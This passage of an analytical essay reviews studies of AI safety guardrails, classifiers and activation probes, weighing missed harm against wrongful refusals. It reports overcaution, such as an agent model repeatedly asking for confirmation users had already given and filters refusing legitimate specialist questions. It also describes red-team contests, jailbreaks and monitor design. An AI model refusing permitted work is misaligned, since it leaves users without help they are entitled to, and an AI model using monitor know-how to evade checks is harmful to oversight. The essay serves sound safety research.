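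For a single monitor with an adjustable threshold, the hypothesis's claim about false alarms is nearly true by definition. It is more interesting as a claim about different monitors, which the researchers tested by comparing 22 guardrail configurations. Ten were existing products or open-source models. The other 12 used four general-purpose language models as judges, each with simple instructions, detailed instructions, or detailed instructions to reason step by step. The researchers tested them on five collections of attacks and five collections of prompts that were mostly ordinary or alarming but harmless. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the time per check.

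The results for one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, show both kinds of movement. The scores below are averages over the five collections of each type.

| Instructions | Score on attacks | Score on harmless prompts | Seconds per check on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Detailed | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.86 |

Step-by-step reasoning fits the hypothesis because it improved the score on attacks but lowered the score on harmless prompts and took longer. Detailed instructions fit it poorly because they improved the score on attacks without lowering the average score on harmless prompts. They also made checks on harmless prompts faster, though checks on attacks took slightly longer.

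Differences between products are also evidence against a strict trade-off. Enkrypt AI's guardrail scored higher than Guardrails AI's on all ten collections and was about seven times faster. This ranking needs independent confirmation because Kuamr and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, but the Gemini comparison does not involve the company's products.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that no guardrail was best at everything. This is weaker than their hypothesis, because a guardrail that isn't the best at everything may still have room to improve at everything. Their F1 scores also measure each guardrail at only one setting, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference between guardrails comes from the choice of threshold and how much from each guardrail's curve of missed harm against wrongful refusals.

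### Moving along a curve

A small experiment with a biosecurity filter shows the trade-off more directly. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) tested a guard that looks for words from a list of biological terms, including near matches. They gave it 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts and tried three lists: a compact one, a human-curated one, and a comprehensive one that combined the available terms. An attack counted as successful if the guard let the prompt through.

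| Keyword list | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Successful attacks | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 13 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0.567 | 0.033 |
| Curated | 18 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.400 | 0.067 |
| Comprehensive | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 0.267 | 0.433 |

Replacing the compact list with the curated one caught five more harmful prompts and caused one more false alarm. The comprehensive list caught 4 of the 12 harmful prompts that the curated list had missed (33%), but it also blocked 11 of the 28 harmless prompts that the curated list had passed (39%). The extra words did no better than blocking these prompts at random, although the difference between 33% and 39% means little with so few prompts.

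The test also overstates how precise the guard would be in use. With the curated list, 18 of the guard's 20 blocks were correct, but half of the test prompts were harmful. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1 block in 1,000 would be correct.

Rewording the instructions given to a language model that acts as a judge can have a similar effect to changing a threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares four prompts for a judge that looks for indirect injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The prompt with the lowest detection rate caught 11% of the injections, with 1.4% false alarms, and the one with the highest caught 93%, with 18.9% false alarms. Judging either of two specialized classifiers by only one of its error rates would be very misleading. One had a false-alarm rate of 4.2% but detected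 only 8% of indirect injections, while the other detected 99.8% of attacks but blocked 82.4% of harmless prompts.

Meng and Zhang also report a case in which both missed harm and false alarms fell. In tests with automatically generated attacks, extra safety training for the model raised average detection from 67.4% to 91.0% and cut false alarms from 26.8% to 2.7%. The training changed the model and the attacks adapted, so the guard alone doesn't account for the improvement. But a stricter threshold could not have produced it, because a stricter threshold would have raised false alarms.

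### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented attempt to improve the trade-off between missed harm and wrongful refusals comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies as the model writes them. They started with a "constitution", a list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. A language model generated examples of both, which the researchers varied by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards).

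Anthropic first built a strict prototype filter and paid outsiders to attack it. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which made it unusable.

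The researchers then expanded the list of harmless topics, used more training data and recalibrated the thresholds. The improved system covered the same subjects as the prototype and had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. It also stopped more attacks than the prototype in a sample from the earlier contest. The sample favoured the new system somewhat, since the attackers had designed their prompts to beat the old one. Still, it is hard to explain by a change of threshold alone how the false-positive rate fell from tens of percent to below 2% with no loss of detection on the same attacks.

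The figure people usually quote comes from a narrower system that covered only chemical weapons. That system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

The average false-alarm rate over all traffic hides large differences between users. The chemical-weapons system wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which require specialist knowledge. Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry rather than to a fundamental limit of the approach. When they compared classifiers of different sizes at a fixed level of robustness, larger ones generally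 raised fewer false alarms on these questions.

Harmless training examples also improved detection. Adding examples generated from the list of permitted topics improved robustness by more than 40% at the same false-alarm rate. A classifier that recognizes ordinary chemistry gives it low scores, which lets developers set a lower threshold for everything else.

### How the two-stage design works

In the successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The probe computes a weighted sum of activations the model already produces, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

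A false alarm by the probe uses some computation but does not by itself cause a refusal, so the developers can make the probe very sensitive. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial.

In the example with a million requests, the probe would escalate 55,000. If these included 99 of the 100 harmful requests, the share of harmful requests would rise from 1 in 10,000 in all traffic to about 1 in 560 among those escalated. The larger classifier could then refuse 0.9% of what it received, about 500 requests, which is only 0.05% of all traffic. A harmful request that the probe missed would never reach the larger classifier, so the probe's threshold has to be low.

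The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes. Suppose, as in the bell-curve example, that two monitors each separate harmful from harmless inputs by 2 standard deviations, and that their errors are independent. Averaging their scores increases the separation to 2.83 standard deviations, which raises detection from 14% to 40% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the monitors always made the same errors, averaging would not improve detection. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other, and that the combination stopped more attacks than either monitor alone.

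The probe's training also reduces false alarms. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger it. They gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. Without this weighting, training would have penalized the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a reply that later became harmful.

### Comparing like with like

Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the two systems covered different subjects and ran on different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues made a fairer comparison by building their own version of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, and measuring it alongside three newer designs. They paid people to attack each system and counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight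 forbidden questions.

| System | Compute relative to the older design (%) | Vulnerabilities found / attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036 |
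| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050 |

On this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, rather than by 87%. The final system was still better than the older design on every measure. Its compute figure of 3.5% is relative to the older classifiers, while Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to the language model's own computation.

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that the curve moved. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, so neither had an advantage from a looser threshold. The classifier that read prompt and reply together had about half as many vulnerabilities per attempt and half as many refusals in production. Its input included more of each exchange, which can increase the total variation distance, but it used 50% more computation.

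Adding the probe to the two-stage design raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050% and lowered the vulnerability rate, as a stricter threshold would. The clear gain was an eightfold reduction in computation.

The vulnerability rates are imprecise because they come from few events. If the final system had been exactly as vulnerable as the older one, attackers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with the older system's 13 in 695,000, which is better evidence of an improvement. But the systems guarded different models, and the researchers changed some of the questions and rewards between contests. Expert attackers outside the contest also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe,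 though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The refusal rates count every block, including correct ones. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful and the final system caught 95% of harmful requests, nearly a fifth of its refusals would be correct, and the rate of wrongful refusals would be about 0.04%.

### Guards that read meaning

Filters for agents have to decide whether a user has authorized an action. A keyword filter that looks for "yes" or "confirm" would block a user who wrote "go ahead and delete the staging database as we discussed", and an attacker could get past it by using those words.

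In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) used a separate language model for this decision. Before each tool call, their "checkpoint" checks that the call has all the required information and that the system is in the expected state. It also uses the separate model to judge from the conversation whether the user has approved the action. They tested it on simulated personnel and server-management tasks, with 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones. Each cell below gives the percentage of hazardous scenarios blocked, followed by the percentage of safe tasks completed.

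| Agent's model | No safeguard | Safety instructions in the prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |

With safety instructions, GPT-4o blocked more hazardous actions but completed only 1 of the 24 safe tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Compared with no safeguard, the checkpoint increased both the hazardous actions blocked and the safe tasks completed for six of the seven models tested. The seventh, Llama, completed fewer safe tasks.

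Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian conclude that the trade-off depends on the guard's "semantic sensitivity", meaning how explicit an approval it requires, and can be tuned. But tuning this sensitivity only trades missed harm for wrongful refusals, or the reverse, so the improvement in both figures more likely came from the guard's ability to recognize approval in ordinary language. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that ability, because the checkpoint's other tests also contributed. The checkpoint also tested for the same three kinds of problem that the researchers had used to build the scenarios, so it may do worse on problems that nobody anticipated.

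A monitor can also get information about meaning from a model's activations. The probe in *Safety Beyond the Interface* has only 12.6 million parameters, but it had an F1 score of 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, a collection of labeled conversations, compared with 77.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. On another collection, BeaverTails, the probe scored 82.7% and the best 7-billion-parameter guard scored 89.9%. The probe had the advantage of training on other examples from the same collections.

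*When Benchmarks Lie* compares an activation probe with Llama Guard at similar false-alarm rates, 3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for Llama Guard. The probe's detection rate was 30.6 percentage points higher for jailbreaks and 25.7 points higher for indirect injections, but it detected only 64.7% of openly harmful requests, compared with 97.4% for Llama Guard. Which monitor offers the better trade-off therefore depends on the attack, and a developer might do better by combining them.

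### Changes to Claude Fable 5's filters

Anthropic adjusted its filters again in 2026. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocked, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. A high detection rate for a known technique is useful, but it doesn't predict how well the classifier will block attackers who change their approach.

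In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's own tests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026) that the company changed the classifier to better distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones. This would improve the trade-off between missed harm and wrongful refusals. But a looser threshold would also reduce blocks, so the 85% figure can't establish an improvement without detection rates measured on the same attacks before and after the change.

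The model still restricts specialized biology research and drug development. As expected from the toxicologist example, these restrictions affect the users whose legitimate questions are most like an attacker's.

### What a moving frontier rules out

Test results from the two generations of Constitutional Classifiers refute some claims that stopping attacks requires a fixed rate of wrongful refusals, such as "any filter that stops this many attacks must refuse at least 1% of harmless requests". This holds at least for the attacks and traffic on which Anthropic tested the classifiers.

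However, repeated improvements cannot prove that filters have no final limit. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and 20 of these are identical in wording and context to requests from 1,000 legitimate users. A perfect filter could block the other 80 without refusing any legitimate users. To block the remaining 20, it would have to refuse all 1,000 legitimate users. If it could refuse only 500 of them, it would have to choose among the identical requests at random and would block about 90 harmful requests in total.

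Suppose that successive filters catch 60, 70 and 78 harmful requests, each with fewer false alarms than the last. Each new filter shows that the previous trade-off was not fundamental, but none shows that beyond 80, catching more harmful requests will mean more wrongful refusals. The total variation bound doesn't show this either. The shared requests make up 20% of harmful traffic and only 0.1% of harmless traffic, so the total variation distance is 0.999. The bound therefore permits almost perfect detection with almost no false alarms, even though catching each of the last 20 harmful requests means wrongly refusing 50 harmless ones.

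To find such a limit, researchers would have to study the requests instead of the filters, and estimate how often people with good and bad intentions send the same request. That rate would differ by topic.
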